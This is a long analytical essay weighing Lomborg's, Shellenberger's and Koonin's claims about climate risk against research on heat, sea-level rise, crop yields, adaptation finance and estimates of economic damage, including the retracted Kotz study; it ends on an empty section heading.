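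A few places around the Persian Gulf and in Pakistan have already reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for an hour or two. Sherwood and Huber calculated that heat above this limit would begin to make some regions uninhabitable at about 7°C of global warming. At 11–12°C, those regions would include the places where most people now live. In the High scenario, the range for 2100 extends up to 4.4°C. Humid heat could therefore make parts of South Asia and the Gulf very dangerous for anyone without cooling, but it could not make the planet uninhabitable this century.

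### Death counts and survival

The estimates of how warming changes the number of temperature-related deaths disagree even about the direction:

| Place | Period | Net change in deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| World | Late 2010s, compared with the early 2000s | 166,000 fewer |
| 854 European cities | 2025 | 10,300 fewer |
| Americans on Medicare | To 2075 | About 50,000 fewer |
| 854 European cities | 2015–2099, hottest scenario, little adaptation | About 28,000 more |
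| World | 2050 | 430,000 more |

This disagreement matters a great deal for how much to spend on limiting warming, but very little for human survival. About 60 million people die each year, and even the largest figure in the table would add less than 1% to that. A century of deaths at that rate would total 43 million, more than twice as many as in the First World War. That is still far below the roughly 800 million deaths that would make up a global catastrophe, and the 43 million would be spread over generations.

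Lomborg's numbers are equally weak evidence that civilisation is safe, because they describe ordinary years rather than the small chance of a collapse. The mortality curves also come from societies with working hospitals, power grids and food supplies. Researchers can use them to predict how many people would die in a hotter version of such a society, but not whether its institutions would survive the heat. During a long blackout in a heatwave, for example, people would lose air conditioning when they needed it most, and a curve based on years with reliable electricity would underestimate the deaths.

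## Adapting to higher seas and lower crop yields

Lomborg and Shellenberger expect people to adapt to most effects of warming. Their main examples are countries building higher dikes as the sea rises and farmers growing more food despite the heat. Adaptation can rule out an existential catastrophe without preventing most of the harm, as long as it keeps societies working and fed. Floods could drive millions of people from their homes, and a few island states could disappear, without bringing civilisation anywhere near collapse.

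### How far the sea will rise

Seas rise because water expands as it warms and because melting glaciers and ice sheets add more of it. The IPCC's sixth assessment projects that by 2100 the sea will likely be 44–76 cm above its 1995–2014 average under a scenario close to current policy, and 63–101 cm above it under the retired SSP5-8.5 scenario. The IPCC could not rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres if the ice sheets break up quickly.

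Shellenberger expects the sea to rise slowly enough for societies to adjust. He cites older IPCC figures of 66 cm in a medium scenario and 83 cm in a high one. A rise of 80 cm in a century averages 8 mm a year, less than twice the rate in 2024. Most of the danger comes from storms, because when the sea is higher, a surge can flow over a dike that would once have stopped it.

### Flood costs with and without higher dikes

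Lomborg's main example of a flood forecast that leaves out higher dikes comes from *The Uninhabitable Earth*, in which David Wallace-Wells warns that flooding could cost $14 trillion a year by 2100, or even $100 trillion. Both estimates keep dikes at their present height while the sea rises and people become much richer. Svetlana Jevrejeva and colleagues, who produced the lower estimate, wrote that all coastal nations would in fact continue to adapt.

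The higher estimate comes from the top of the range in *Coastal flood damage and adaptation costs under 21st century sea-level rise* (Hinkel, Lincke and colleagues, 2014). Their model combines the height of the world's coastal land, the number and wealth of the people living there, and the height of storm floods. They ran it assuming either that countries maintain their dikes but never raise them, or that countries raise them to match the sea, and raise them further as coasts become richer and more crowded.

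Hinkel and colleagues project that if nobody raises dikes, the sea will flood between 0.2% and 4.6% of the world's people every year by 2100 and cause damage worth 0.3–9.3% of global output. They call that assumption implausible and include it only because other researchers often use it. Raising dikes would cut the number of people flooded about a hundredfold and the damage by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and would cost $12–71 billion a year.

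Lomborg illustrates the difference with one of their cases, a rich world in which the sea rises by 64–86 cm (costs are in 2005 dollars):

| Case | People flooded each year | Flood damage per year | Spending on dikes per year | Total cost as a share of global output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.4 million | $11 billion | $13 billion | 0.05% |
| 2100, dikes not raised | 187 million | $55 trillion | $24 billion | 5.3% |
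| 2100, dikes raised | 15,000 | $38 billion | $48 billion | 0.008% |

More recent modelling also finds that defences work. *Economic motivation for raising coastal flood defenses in Europe* estimates that building the defences that make economic sense would cut Europe's yearly flood damage in 2100 by 96–98%, which would still leave €9–24 billion a year. *The macroeconomic effects of adapting to high-end sea-level rise* considers a faster rise and finds that building defences and moving away are both very effective at limiting flood costs. China would suffer especially badly if it did neither.

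Lomborg is right that nobody should present the cost of flooding behind dikes of today's height as a forecast. But the last row of his table depends on people becoming about ten times as rich as today. He says the results are much the same in the study's other cases, but Hinkel and colleagues point out an exception. In their poorest scenario, the world has 14.1 billion people in 2100, with about a sixth of the income per person assumed in his table, so they build lower dikes. If the sea flooded 4.6% of them each year without higher dikes, that would be about 650 million people. Even if higher dikes cut that number a hundredfold, the sea would still flood more than 6 million people a year, nearly twice as many as in 2000.

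Wealth matters so much because the model assumes that richer people demand safer coasts. Jevrejeva and colleagues mostly let countries raise dikes only enough to match the rise in sea level, which cut their estimate of damage by 88%, from $14 trillion to about $1.7 trillion. Lomborg calls this kind of adaptation "extremely stingy". But he also notes that American coastal cities have much lower standards of protection than European ones, so wealth does not guarantee good dikes. A long depression or war would also leave a country less able to build them, which makes adaptation least reliable in the futures that people concerned about collapse fear most.

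Dikes can also make a rare disaster worse by encouraging people to settle behind them. Hinkel and colleagues warn that protecting much of the developed coast increases the risk of catastrophe if a defence fails. When levees failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80% of the city flooded. The Global Climate Forum (2014), Hinkel's research institute, adds that property and tourism companies prefer to build on the waterfront, which makes it hard to keep new buildings out of danger.

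### The Netherlands and Japan

Shellenberger gives the Netherlands as an example of successful adaptation. The land gradually sank, leaving a third of the country below sea level, in places by seven metres. The Dutch became rich despite this, and their engineers are now helping Bangladesh prepare for higher seas.

Japan has had to adapt much faster. The earthquake of March 2011 lowered parts of its north-east coast by as much as 1.2 metres within minutes, more than the sea is likely to rise this century. High tides began to flood harbours and streets, so the authorities raised the ground and the quays.

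The Dutch and Japanese cases are good evidence that a capable state can keep people safe below sea level and can cope with a sudden change of about a metre. They are weaker evidence about poorer countries. The Dutch had centuries to learn, and after a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, they spent over forty years building new defences. Japan had to repair only part of its coast, and the rest of a very rich country paid for the work. Bangladesh's income per person is less than a twentieth of the Netherlands'.

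Poor countries can still save many lives cheaply. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, but Cyclone Sidr, a comparable storm, killed about 3,400 in 2007. By then the country had built shelters and a warning system, which protect people but not their houses or fields.

### Deltas, atolls and salt water

Protection makes the most economic sense where many people and valuable buildings are crowded together. Lomborg cites a finding that 13% of the world's coastline is worth defending under any assumptions about sea-level rise, wealth or the discount rate. That 13% contains 90% of the people on coastal floodplains and 96% of the property. The other 10% of people live where the case for a dike is less certain, and many of them may eventually have to move. Hinkel and colleagues estimated that 93–310 million people lived below the level of a once-in-a-century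 flood in 2010, so this group would be roughly 9–31 million.

Many deltas are also lower than researchers thought. Wageningen University & Research's *Sea levels are much higher than often assumed. How is that possible?* (2026) reports that Philip Minderhoud, then a doctoral student, travelled through Vietnam's Mekong delta in 2015 with maps that showed the land one and a half to two metres above the sea. The water was far higher than that almost everywhere. Minderhoud and Katharina Seeger have since found similar errors in most studies of coastal hazards, which had not properly matched land heights to measured sea levels. According to Nature Asia (2026), with these errors corrected, a one-metre rise would put up to 37% more land below sea level than previously estimated, affecting 77–132 million people.

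PreventionWeb (2026) notes that the errors mostly concern deltas and islands in poorer countries, and that the study did not consider whether dikes protect the land. The study therefore raises the estimate of how many people need protection without showing that they will be flooded. Lomborg anticipated this kind of correction and calculated that even if it tripled the cost of dikes, flooding in his rich-world scenario would still cost a smaller share of output than in 2000.

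Many deltas are also sinking as people pump water from the ground. Hinkel and colleagues report that this can raise the sea relative to the land ten times as fast as climate change does. A government can control this sinking, unlike the global sea level. Parts of Tokyo sank by more than four metres in the twentieth century, and the sinking nearly stopped after the city restricted pumping.

Dikes are less useful against salt. In a delta, a higher sea pushes salt water further up the rivers in the dry season and into the ground beneath the fields. Dikes can also harm a delta by keeping out the river floods that build up the land with silt. Atolls depend on a thin layer of rainwater that floats on the salt water underground. Waves that wash over an island can spoil this layer for months or years, so an atoll can run short of drinking water long before the sea covers it.

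These losses would be permanent for the people who suffer them, but most of humanity could continue without the land. *A review of estimating population exposure to sea-level rise* cites an older estimate that a rise of 0.5–2 metres would displace 72–187 million people over the century without protection, and 41,000–305,000 with it. The highest figure is 2.4% of the world's population.

### Building fast enough

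Large sea defences take decades to plan and build. Venice flooded disastrously in 1966 and first closed its new barriers against a high tide in 2020. At 8 mm a year, the sea would rise 43 cm in those 54 years. Planners therefore have to start long before they know how high the water will be, and a barrier designed for half a metre of sea-level rise may be out of date soon after it opens.

The sea will also keep rising long after 2100 because the deep ocean and ice sheets respond slowly to warmer air. The IPCC expects a rise of 2–3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 19–22 metres if it reaches 5°C. *Stabilization of global temperature at 1.5°C and 2.0°C* extends flood modelling to 2300 but assumes a constant population after 2100, so its results beyond that date are only indicative.

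No plausible dike could protect a whole delta from a sea 20 metres higher, so people would have to abandon many of today's great ports. But over 2,000 years, that rise would average about a centimetre a year. If it stays that slow, people could move inland as they replace old buildings, since most buildings last less than two centuries. The loss of land and history would be immense, but civilisation should be able to survive it.

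### Shellenberger's case on food

Shellenberger argues that food production will keep growing despite climate change because it depends more on tractors, irrigation and fertiliser than on the climate. He relies on the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which expects yields to rise significantly under a wide range of climate scenarios. He says that even farmers in sub-Saharan Africa could increase their yields by 40% through better technology alone, and that the world already grows enough food for ten billion people.

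The record supports him. Farmers have tripled food production since the 1960s, according to *Addressing global hotspots of drought-related crop production losses*, though they did it with a narrow set of crops, some of them less able to withstand bad weather. That is growth of almost 2% a year while the planet warmed by about a degree.

### How much farmers adapt

Until recently, most projections of future harvests assumed that farmers would adapt either perfectly or not at all. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, tried to measure how farmers actually adapt. They collected harvest records for maize, soybeans, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. These crops provide two-thirds of the calories people get from crops.

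Nobody records every farmer's decisions about seed, fertiliser and planting dates, so the researchers inferred their effects from harvests. They assumed that farmers with similar climates, incomes and irrigation make similar choices. Suppose a week of extreme heat cuts the maize harvest by 10% in a cool region but by only 6% in a hot region that is otherwise alike. The difference measures how much farmers in the hot region have gained by adapting. As the cool region warms, its farmers should adapt too, and their loss from such a week should shrink towards 6%.

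Even with this adaptation, Hultgren and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming reduces food production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Adaptation and higher incomes offset 23% of the loss in 2050 and 34% at the end of the century under very high emissions, but 6% and 12% under moderate emissions. Adaptation protects rice the most and has no statistically detectable effect on wheat losses.

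The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt* puts the total loss in yields at 8% by 2050, whatever happens to emissions. By 2100 the loss is 11% if emissions fall quickly to net zero and 24% if they keep rising unchecked. Some of the largest losses are in rich farming regions with mild climates, where farmers have little experience of extreme heat. American maize yields fall by about 45% in the very high emissions scenario.

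The most striking numbers come from that scenario, RCP8.5, which scenario designers now consider implausible. In the Medium scenario, the world would warm by about another 1.5°C by 2100. At 120 kilocalories per degree, each person would lose about 180 kilocalories a day, roughly two slices of bread.

The method may also underestimate how well farmers will cope. It measures what they do with current technology, so it can't include a heat-tolerant wheat that nobody has bred yet, and it leaves out moving crops to cooler land. Hultgren and colleagues describe the losses as a measure of how much innovation, new cropland or further adaptation the world might need.

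### Lower than today or lower than otherwise

A 24% loss of yield means that a field in 2100 will produce 24% less than it would have without further climate change, not 24% less than it does now. *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions* measures its losses in the same way, against a simulation in which warming does not affect crops. Newspaper readers can easily take such figures to mean that harvests will shrink.

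Whether harvests do shrink depends on how fast technology improves them:

| Yearly growth in yields from better technology | Yields in 2100 compared with 2025, with an 11% climate loss | With a 24% climate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% higher | 60% higher |
| 0.5% | 29% higher | 10% higher |
| 0.25% | 7% higher | 8% lower |

The UN expects the population to grow by about a quarter by 2100. Yield growth of 1% a year would leave more food per person even with the larger climate loss, but growth of 0.5% would not, unless farmers cultivated more land or people fed fewer crops to animals. Shellenberger's claim that output will keep rising fits Hultgren and colleagues' results if technology keeps improving at roughly its past pace. But he is wrong to treat the climate's effect as minor, because a loss of a quarter of the world's potential harvest would be huge.

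The margin is smallest in the poorest places. Hultgren and colleagues project that yields there would fall by 28% under very high emissions, mainly because of losses in cassava. If technology raised African yields by 40% and climate change then cut them by 28%, they would be only 1% higher than today (1.40 × 0.72 = 1.01), while sub-Saharan Africa's population more than doubles. African farmers could raise yields by much more than 40%, because most still use very little fertiliser or irrigation. They may also have to grow different crops. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* finds that even at 1.5–2°C of warming, some farmland near the equator will have a climate in which nobody now grows any of the 30 crops studied.

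### Hunger

About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). The share has fallen for three years in a row, from 8.6% in 2022. At a briefing on the figures, the United Nations gave a range of 608–696 million people. A broader measure, which includes people who can't reliably afford enough food, covers 25.8% of the world's population but 56.6% of Africa's, according to IISD (2026).

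Falling hunger is evidence against the idea that warming is already causing mass starvation. Warming could still be damaging crops, though, and hunger might have fallen faster in a stable climate. If the world already grows enough food for ten billion people, those 645 million are hungry mainly because of poverty and war, but lower yields would still hurt them by raising prices. Besides gradual losses, several major harvests could fail in the same year, a risk that a steady average can hide.

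### Hard and soft limits

The IPCC says that people reach a limit to adaptation when they can no longer protect what they value from intolerable risks. The limit is hard if nothing they could do would keep the risk tolerable, which an atoll without fresh water may face. It is soft if solutions may exist but are not currently available to them, often because they lack money or a competent government, as when a farmer can't afford salt-tolerant seed.

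The IPCC judges that some coral reefs and other ecosystems have already reached hard limits to adaptation, and that some small farmers and households on low-lying coasts have reached soft ones. Above 1.5°C of warming, shortages of fresh water could become a hard limit for small islands. These findings contradict the claim that people can adapt to everything. But they are not forecasts of collapse, because the IPCC defines a limit by what particular people or ecosystems can tolerate. A fishing village that has to move has reached a limit, even if its inhabitants resettle successfully inland.

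### Paying for adaptation

Soft limits are largely financial. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme estimate that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt. They received $28–32 billion in international public finance in 2024, only $1 billion more than in 2023. Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple this support by 2035, but after inflation even that would cover only 20–29% of the need. The estimate excludes what private companies will have to spend to protect themselves, which could double the total.

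The next UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Turkey on 22 November 2026 without an overall pact because countries disagreed about fossil fuels. But they approved further work on how to measure progress in adaptation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gap because it leaves out what developing countries spend from their own budgets. The world as a whole could afford the sum, which is less than 0.3% of global output. But the Netherlands and Japan show what countries can do when they have the money, and rich countries have so far been slow to provide it to others. Poor countries will therefore have to pay for much of their own protection, and how well they can do so depends on how fast their economies grow.

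## Climate damage as a share of economic output

Economists put a money value on flooded houses, lost harvests and heat deaths to add them up, and they usually express the total as a percentage of the world's economic output. Lomborg's total is 3.6% in a world 4°C warmer, and Koonin calls the net effect "minimal". Newer studies, based on how economies responded to past temperature changes, put the loss in 2100 at a few percent to more than half. These figures compare output in a future year with what it would have been that year with less warming or none, not with today's output.

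### The derivation of Lomborg's 3.6%

Lomborg's number comes from the work of William Nordhaus, an American economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2018. His model DICE simulates the economy and the climate together. It contains a damage function, a formula that turns a level of warming into a percentage loss of output:

D = a × T²

D is the loss as a fraction of world output, T is the warming in °C, and the coefficient a determines how steeply the damage rises. Because the formula squares T, doubling the warming quadruples the damage.

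To estimate a, Nordhaus and his co-author Andrew Moffat gathered 38 published estimates of total damage in 2017 and fitted a curve to them, giving more weight to recent and independent work. Lomborg reports that the curve gives a loss of 2.9% at 4°C. No study covered every kind of harm, and many left out lost species, acidifying oceans and melting permafrost, so Nordhaus and Moffat added a quarter to the result. That makes 3.64%, and therefore:

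a = 0.0364 ÷ 4² = 0.00227

The same formula gives a loss of 1.9% at 2.9°C, the central estimate for 2100 if policies stay as they were in 2025. That is about half of Lomborg's headline figure. At 4.4°C, the top of the range in the High scenario, the loss is 4.4%.

Lomborg admits that the extra quarter is "somewhat of a judgment call", since it puts a number on harms that nobody has analysed. But he thinks the total is more likely to be too high than too low, because the curve leaves out some of the protection that wealth brings. In a rival model called FUND, people suffer less from most effects of warming as they get richer. Malaria might spread in a warmer climate, for example, but a country that can afford good health care can almost eliminate it. He points out that a 2018 IPCC report put the loss at 2.6% for 3.66°C of warming, slightly below what his formula gives.

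### What the studies count

Richard Tol, a Dutch economist at the University of Sussex, has collected 69 estimates of total damage from 39 studies. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2024) describes the methods behind them. In the older studies, researchers listed the effects, multiplied each by a price and added up the results. Other researchers put the physical effects into a model of the whole economy, in which a farmer whose land becomes less productive uses more fertiliser and labour, and changes in price spread the loss to other industries. Some studies compare hot places with cold ones today and assume that a country that warms will come to resemble one that is already warm. A few studies rely on estimates from experts.

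All of these methods have weaknesses. A list of separate effects misses how one makes another worse, as when a water shortage hurts farming. Models of the whole economy use national accounts, which leave out the value of health and nature beyond what people spend on them. Comparisons between places capture how people have actually adapted, but hot and cold countries also differ in many ways besides temperature.

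Some harms have no market price. Economists value them by asking what loss of income would make people equally worse off, so a harm valued at 0.1% of output is as bad as a 0.1% cut in income. They usually value deaths by what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. If warming caused 100,000 extra deaths a year and each counted as $2 million, the total would be $200 billion, or nearly 0.2% of world output, even if production did not fall. Many studies use a lower value for poorer countries, so the same number of deaths there adds less to the total.

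Nine of the studies break down their totals. Where one of them omitted a type of harm, Tol filled the gap with the average from those that included it:

| Effect of 2.5°C of warming | Change as a share of world income |
|---|---|
| Workers less productive, mainly because of heat | −0.64% |
| Health | −0.48% |
| Less pleasant climate | −0.33% |
| Farming | −0.23% |
| Catastrophes | −0.21% |
| Ecosystems other than wetlands | −0.20% |
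| Ten smaller losses, including energy, water and land | −0.90% |
| Changes in how people use their time | +0.29% |
| Total | −2.7% |

Filling the gaps raised the average total by 72%, far more than the 25% that Nordhaus and Moffat allowed for omissions. If the same 72% applied at 4°C, their damage estimate of 2.9% of output would rise to 5% instead of 3.64%. But the largest item in the table, the effect of heat on workers, may be too high, because many of the models take it from a single study that assumes air conditioning will stay at its existing level.

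Of the total, 46% is harm to people's welfare that is not counted as lost production. Lomborg writes that climate change will leave us with "97 percent of our welfare". That figure therefore depends on how well economists have priced health, nature and comfort, and on how well they can predict what farms and factories will produce.

A world total also adds up the dollars lost, regardless of how many people lose them. Hot, poor countries lose the largest share of their income but contribute little to world output, so most countries lose more than the global average, and that average is a poor guide to the future of people in Niger or Bangladesh. In Tol's data, a country with a tenth of another's income loses about 4 percentage points more, and so does one that is about 10°C hotter.

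### Koonin's "minimal" and Yohe's reply

In an excerpt from *Unsettled*, Koonin calls the economic effect minimal, based on the IPCC's fifth assessment. It plots some twenty published estimates, which put the economic loss from warming of up to 3°C at 3% or less. Spread over eighty years, a 3% loss lowers yearly growth from 2% to about 1.96%, which Koonin calls "at most a bump in the road".

He makes a similar calculation for the United States with figures from the Fourth National Climate Assessment. If the economy grows by 2% a year, it will increase from $20 trillion to $80 trillion by 2090. A further 5°C of warming would make it 4% smaller, which means reaching $80 trillion two years later. His arithmetic is right, although 4% of $80 trillion is $3.2 trillion a year.

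Koonin also relies on the first finding of the IPCC's chapter on economics, which Tol helped to lead. The finding is that for most sectors the effect of climate change will be "small relative to the impacts of other drivers", such as population, technology and government. But an effect can be small relative to other drivers and still be large in absolute terms. If technology makes an industry five times as large, a climate loss of 20% is small beside that growth, but few people would call it minimal.

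The IPCC's sixth assessment, as quoted by Econlib, warns that with warming above 4°C and limited adaptation, the economic loss in 2100 could exceed the losses from the 2008–2009 recession and the 2020 pandemic. World output fell by about 1% in 2009 and 3% in 2020, so the warning is consistent with a loss only slightly above Koonin's estimate or with an enormous one.

Gary Yohe called such estimates "woefully incomplete" in Scientific American. He doesn't offer a better one, but he cites a warning from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, that the insurance industry is not covering enough of the growing risk. Tol's 72% is evidence that Yohe is right about the gaps. But increasing a 3% loss by 72% brings it to only about 5%, which Koonin could still call small compared with a century of growth. His conclusion is wrong only if the estimates have missed much larger losses.

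In another objection quoted by Econlib, Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, says that figures for long-run output can hide terrible harm. American bombing destroyed more than half of North Vietnam's bridges and nearly 60% of its power plants, and killed at least tens of thousands of people. Two economists later found no lasting effects on poverty or consumption in Vietnam as of 2002. Kenny argues that only someone without morals would conclude that the bombing had not mattered. His example is a good reason not to call climate damage minimal just because growth continues. It is also evidence of how well a society can recover from destruction, which counts against the claim that climate change will end civilisation.

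### Learning from past temperatures

A competing method uses records of temperature and output from many countries to measure how growth changed in unusually hot years, without listing separate harms. Because hot years occur more or less at random, lasting differences between countries in history or government do not distort the comparison. The method can also capture effects on output that nobody has thought to list.

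Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published the best-known study of this kind in 2015. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, give its equation. Without the terms for rainfall and for each country's own trend, it is:

growth = the country's usual rate + b × T + c × T²

Here T is the country's average temperature in that year. Burke and colleagues found that b is positive and c is negative, so growth rises with temperature up to a yearly average of about 13°C and falls above that. Warming would therefore raise growth in Russia and lower it in India. They projected that, with very high emissions, world output in 2100 would be 23% lower than without climate change.

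Their loss is much larger than Lomborg's mainly because they assume that heat goes on affecting the economy for longer. When a hot year cuts output by, say, 1%, economists call the loss a level effect if the economy later catches up with its old path, and a growth effect if it never does. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains that the difference becomes very large when the heat is permanent. With a level effect, output settles somewhat below its old path, but with a growth effect, each hot year adds another permanent loss, so the gap widens for as long as the heat lasts.

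Small growth effects therefore add up. The table starts from growth of 2% a year:

| Cut in yearly growth (percentage points) | Output after 75 years (today = 1) | Loss compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | – |
| 0.04 (Koonin's figure) | 4.3 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 52% |

A one-off loss of 3% of output would still be 3% after 75 years, while a cut of half a percentage point in annual growth would compound to a loss of about 31%. But the planet warms gradually, so the full cut would not arrive at once. If it grew steadily from zero to half a point over the period, the final loss would be about 17%.

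Tol doubts that these studies reveal much about climate change. They measure how an unexpectedly hot year affects an economy, whereas people who live through decades of warming can change their crops, buildings and habits. Equations like the one above also imply that growth would recover only if the climate cooled back to its old temperature, not if it merely stopped warming. Studies that use them disagree even on whether moderate warming helps or hurts the world economy, and the most pessimistic implies that 3°C of warming would end growth. Studies that instead relate growth to the change in temperature all find harm, but their estimates differ tenfold.

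Few economists include growth effects in their estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. *Meta-emulation* (2025) counts only 579 estimates that do, out of 14,152 published. The evidence since 2015 points to an effect between the two extremes. Ishan Nath and colleagues found that the effect of a hot year persists for years but not forever, which implies a loss of 2–3% of output for each degree of warming. At 2.9°C that would be about 6–9%, three to five times what Lomborg's formula gives.

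### Global instead of local temperature

The largest recent estimates come from another change in method. Burke and most of his successors compare each country's growth with its own weather. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Bilal and Känzig instead use the global average temperature, which varies naturally from year to year with volcanic eruptions, the Sun and events such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They identified years warmer or cooler than the trend predicted and tracked world output over the following decade, using data on 173 countries since 1960 and 43 countries since 1860.

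Using data since 1960, Bilal and Känzig found that a jump in global temperature, scaled to 1°C, is followed by a fall in output per person that reaches 14% after six years, with a 95% range of 6–22%. About half of the extra warmth persists for several years. After adjusting for this, they estimated that a permanent rise of 1°C would reduce output by more than 20%. If warming reaches 3°C in 2100, they expect output per person to be 53% below its trend, with a range of 29–77%. They don't assume that warming permanently slows economic growth, so the objection that such estimates come from endlessly compounding losses doesn't apply to theirs.

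When they applied the same method to each country's own temperature, the loss was only about 3% per degree. They think global temperature matters more because it better predicts extreme weather. A warmer ocean puts more moisture into the air everywhere, and in their data a warm year for the planet predicts more extreme heat, drought, wind and rain than a warm year in one country does. Those four extremes account for about half of the effect they found.

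Neal and colleagues tested the same idea in three existing models, including Burke's. They added global temperature and rainfall to each and projected output in 2100 under SSP5-8.5, compared with a low emissions scenario:

| Model | Loss with local weather only | Loss with global weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues (2015) | 28% | 86% |
| Kahn and colleagues (2021) | 4% | 19% |
| Kotz and colleagues (2024) | 11% | 40% |

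Neal and colleagues suggest that trade is part of the reason. A country with a failed harvest can normally import food from a country with a good one, but when the whole planet has a hot year, many countries may have bad harvests at once. This is plausible, though they say nobody has tested it yet. The losses they project would also be much smaller in the scenarios adopted in 2026, because SSP5-8.5 is more than a degree warmer than any of them.

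There are several reasons to be cautious about estimates based on global temperature. Researchers have only one series of global temperatures, so a recession that happens to follow a warm year can look like an effect of the heat. Bilal and Känzig control for past recessions, interest rates and commodity prices, and get similar results from different periods. But natural swings in global temperature are usually a small fraction of a degree, so estimating the effect of 2°C of further warming means extrapolating far beyond them. Bilal and Känzig also acknowledge that their method captures adaptation imperfectly.

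Bilal and Känzig's estimate has also changed a lot. An earlier version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* put the loss at 12% per degree. The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute, which belongs to a German investment firm, accused the two economists of concealing how uncertain their main finding was. The newer version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026, gives wide ranges for its results.

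The results also imply that the world would now be more than 20% richer if it had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. Bilal and Känzig argue that nobody noticed this loss because it built up slowly and ordinary economic fluctuations hid it. They may be right, but that would also make their claim hard to check against the historical record.

### The retracted study

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in *Nature* that quickly became one of the most cited in the field. They used data from about 1,600 regions instead of whole countries, and included daily temperature swings and extreme rain as well as yearly averages. They estimated that the world would lose 19% of its income by mid-century, or $38 trillion a year. By 2100 the loss would reach 62% in a very high emissions scenario. The Network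 for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial regulators, updated its climate scenarios with these results, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

In August 2025 Hsiang and two co-authors reported that much of the 62% came from faulty figures for Uzbekistan in 1995–1999. Without Uzbekistan, which produces about a thousandth of the world's output, the loss in 2100 fell to 23% (Woodward and Ballard, *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*, 2025). According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the faulty figures had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the economy appeared to jump hugely between 1999 and 2000, and the statistical model counted this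 as real growth.

Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, raised a separate problem. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions do not provide 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. Kotz and his co-authors had not properly allowed for this, which made their results look more certain than they were. When Schötz corrected for it, the results were not statistically significant.

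Kotz and his co-authors fixed the Uzbek data, added further controls and allowed for links between regions up to 500 km apart. Their estimate of the loss by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the three retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they took full responsibility and would submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that they still had not solved the problem he raised, because the economies of distant regions can also rise and fall together if they belong to the same economic zone.

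The retraction shows how fragile these estimates can be, since a few years of data from a small economy nearly tripled the result. It does not show that climate damage is small. Even without Uzbekistan, the original method gave a loss of 23% in 2100, the same as Burke and colleagues had found and more than six times Lomborg's figure. Hsiang, who helped to expose the error, also co-wrote the 2015 study. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not*, he told the *New York Times* that for a decade most people had considered even 20% by 2100 "an insanely large number".

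### The newest totals

Nordhaus has since raised his estimate. The 2023 version of DICE, which he built with Lint Barrage, puts the damage at 3.1% of output for 3°C of warming and about 5.5% for 4°C, compared with 2.0% and 3.64% from Lomborg's formula. *Methodology Matters* (Howard and Sterner, 2026) divides the 3.1% into 1.6 points for ordinary damage, 0.5 for omissions, and 1 for tipping points, at which part of the climate system begins to change by its own dynamics. Lomborg's essay of September 2024 still uses the totals from his 2020 article, but readers who trust his figure because it is Nordhaus's now have reason to use a higher one.

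Tol's review gives a central estimate of a 1.4% loss at 2.5°C of warming and 4.2% at 5°C, before allowing for omissions. He concludes that the studies agree on a loss of at most 10%, so a century of climate change is no worse than losing a decade of growth. That is a fair summary of his table up to about 4°C, but the table also includes a survey in which experts expected losses of 16% at 5°C and 25% at 7°C. He also finds that bad surprises are likely to be larger than good ones.

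Howard and Sterner reach much higher totals with 105 estimates from 38 studies. They separated the results by whether each study included catastrophes and growth effects. At 3°C of warming, ordinary damage is 3.2% of output. Growth effects raise this to 9.2%, and catastrophes bring the total to 18.5%. But only the 3.2% has solid statistical support. The catastrophe estimate is so imprecise that it could be zero, and the growth estimate included the retracted study. When Howard and Sterner replaced that study with the critics' corrected version, the growth effect fell by about half.

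Tol also disagrees with Howard and Sterner about how to do such reviews. He accuses them of misreading papers, counting some estimates twice and mixing level and growth effects in their earlier work. Howard and Sterner reply that reviews which ignore differences in method produce misleadingly low averages, and that Barrage and Nordhaus's own data can give 9% instead of 3.1%. The dispute doesn't yield a single number, but for warming of about 3°C, the evidence fits a loss of roughly 3–10% better than it fits either Koonin's "minimal" loss or the loss of half the world's output.

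Hsiang (2025), in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change*, reviews research on health, conflict, food, disasters and migration as well as economic output. He concludes that unchecked warming would probably do substantial and unequal harm and could be "potentially destabilizing". Output totals can't capture the possibility of destabilization.

### Whether any formula works at 4°C and above

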